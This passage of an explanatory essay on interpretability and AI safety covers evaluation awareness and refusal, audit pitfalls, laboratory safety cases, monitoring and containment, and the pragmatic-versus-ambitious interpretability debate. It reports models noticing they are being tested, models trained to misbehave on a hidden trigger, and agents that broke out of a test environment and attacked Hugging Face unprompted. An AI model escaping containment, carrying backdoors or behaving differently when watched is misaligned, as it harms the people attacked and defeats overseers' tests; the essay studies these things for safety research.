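so the edit changes everything except the component along $\hat{r}$. If $\rho_A$ is the refusal rate without an edit, $\rho_B$ the rate with the plain edit and $\rho_C$ the rate with the modified one, the total fall divides into two parts:

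$$\rho_A - \rho_B = (\rho_A - \rho_C) + (\rho_C - \rho_B).$$

The last term is the part due to the refusal direction. The researchers divided the rest by whether the unedited model had mentioned a test.

| Route from the edit to refusal | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons contribute less along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
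| Other internal changes, including any unspoken awareness | 39–47% |

About half of the fall therefore came from neurons that carry both kinds of signal, and very little came from the missing text, whose share has a confidence interval that includes zero. The exact division is less certain, because the refusal direction's contribution was measured with all the other changes already in place, and measuring it from an unedited model could give a different share. Feng and colleagues also accept that one direction may not capture the whole refusal signal. The third share can't be credited to unspoken awareness, because it includes every other internal change.

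An engineer can use these results to judge side effects. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of testing and left refusal near its normal level. Fixing more neurons lowered refusal further but had little additional effect on the mentions. Tests of general ability showed no loss of accuracy.

The results also affect what a developer can conclude from such a test. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then observed the model's behaviour. If a vector of this kind also weakens refusal directly, the model will look less safe in the test than it is in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues studied other models and fixed the activations of neurons instead of adding a vector, so their work does not show that this happened with Claude.

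### Auditing safety training

An audit can succeed by finding one fault, and almost any method is good enough for that, since the auditor can confirm the fault by observing the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing systems promising for audits, and they care most about how many real faults a method catches. Declaring a model sound is much harder, because it requires a claim about inputs that nobody has tried.

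An auditor must also measure the right behaviour. Frank put 16 political questions in Chinese to four models from the Qwen family. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (entirely in line with the Chinese government's position).

| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
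| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

An audit that counted refusals would find no censorship in the two newest models, even though their answers were the most slanted. Frank describes this as a change over three generations from refusing to slanting. But the numbers are too small to establish a trend, refusals rose before they fell, and the slant was already strong in 2024. The judge also classed two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as something like refusals. Even without a trend, an explanation of refusal, however good, would not explain the slanted answers that this audit needs to detect.

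Small samples can make results unreliable too. Frank also screened models for how much more they censored questions about China than matched questions about Western countries. For Kimi-K2, the difference fell from 88 percentage points with 8 questions of each kind to 9 with 32. With only 8 questions, one answer changes a rate by 12.5 points.

Further training can make an audit out of date. Feng and colleagues repeated their search at three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Mentions of being tested were about equally frequent after the first two stages and much more frequent after the third, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The number of neurons strongly associated with these mentions also grew. An audit after the second stage would have underestimated how frequent the mentions are in the finished model, and its list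 of neurons would have been incomplete.

Examining a model's internals can leave components untested, just as testing its behaviour can leave inputs untested. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and reports that none exists. The circuit could be in the other 70 percent. They recommend that a report state what the team examined, for example that it found no such circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

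### What laboratories rely on

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. A refusal mechanism could support one claim in such an argument, that the model will decline certain requests. That claim would need evidence covering the languages, wordings and later training that the deployment context allows.

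OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, which do not cover deployment, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds at which a run must stop.

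By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxes, separate virtual machines and clusters with no internet connection. The company also monitors what its models write and do. As part of this work, it has added results on how well a model's chain of thought reveals its behaviour to its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, including the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These results are evidence from the model's text rather than its activations.

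None of these measures uses a refusal direction, circuit or neuron. Anthropic did intervene on the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it targeted evaluation awareness rather than refusal. The absence of refusal research may be partly because of the type of harm involved. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. No user had asked them to do this, so a better understanding of how models decline requests would not obviously have helped.

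### Is usefulness enough?

Researchers disagree about whether safety work needs full mechanistic explanations, and Barez and colleagues set out both positions. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability* on the grounds that researchers can make future AI safer without fully understanding it. They said researchers should choose tasks that they can measure on current models and that resemble the problems they expect later, then use whatever method works best, even if it ignores the model's internals. Barez and colleagues count control of refusal through a single direction among this approach's successes.

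Gao defended *ambitious interpretability* the same year. Its supporters reply that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of more capable systems, because a failure could come from a part that nobody has explained. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this goal, and proposes starting with lenient measures of how faithful a circuit or feature is, improving the methods until they do well on those measures, and then adopting stricter ones such as causal scrubbing.

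Some evidence favours the pragmatists. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often controls behaviour better than altering a model's internals, and that current interpretability tools have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models. Examining a model's internals can also be useful without a full explanation. Researchers have trained some models to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Ordinary tests may miss this behaviour, but a 2024 study detected it from the models' activations.

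Feng and colleagues' results are harder to place. The edit nearly eliminated mentions of testing, as intended, but that result could not show why refusals fell. Answering that question required an experiment on the mechanism but not a complete explanation, because isolating one route was enough to show that the missing text was not the main cause.

For monitors and edits, the pragmatic case is convincing because researchers can directly measure the result they want. It is weaker for audits and safety cases, which have to cover situations outside any set of tasks. But the ambitious programme may not provide a guarantee either. Barez and colleagues cite small networks trained on the mathematics of groups. In 2023, one team published an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, another argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third found that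 both were incomplete. Those networks are far simpler than a chat model, and researchers had studied them in detail. A safety case that relied on an explanation of refusal would need other safeguards that still worked if the explanation were wrong.
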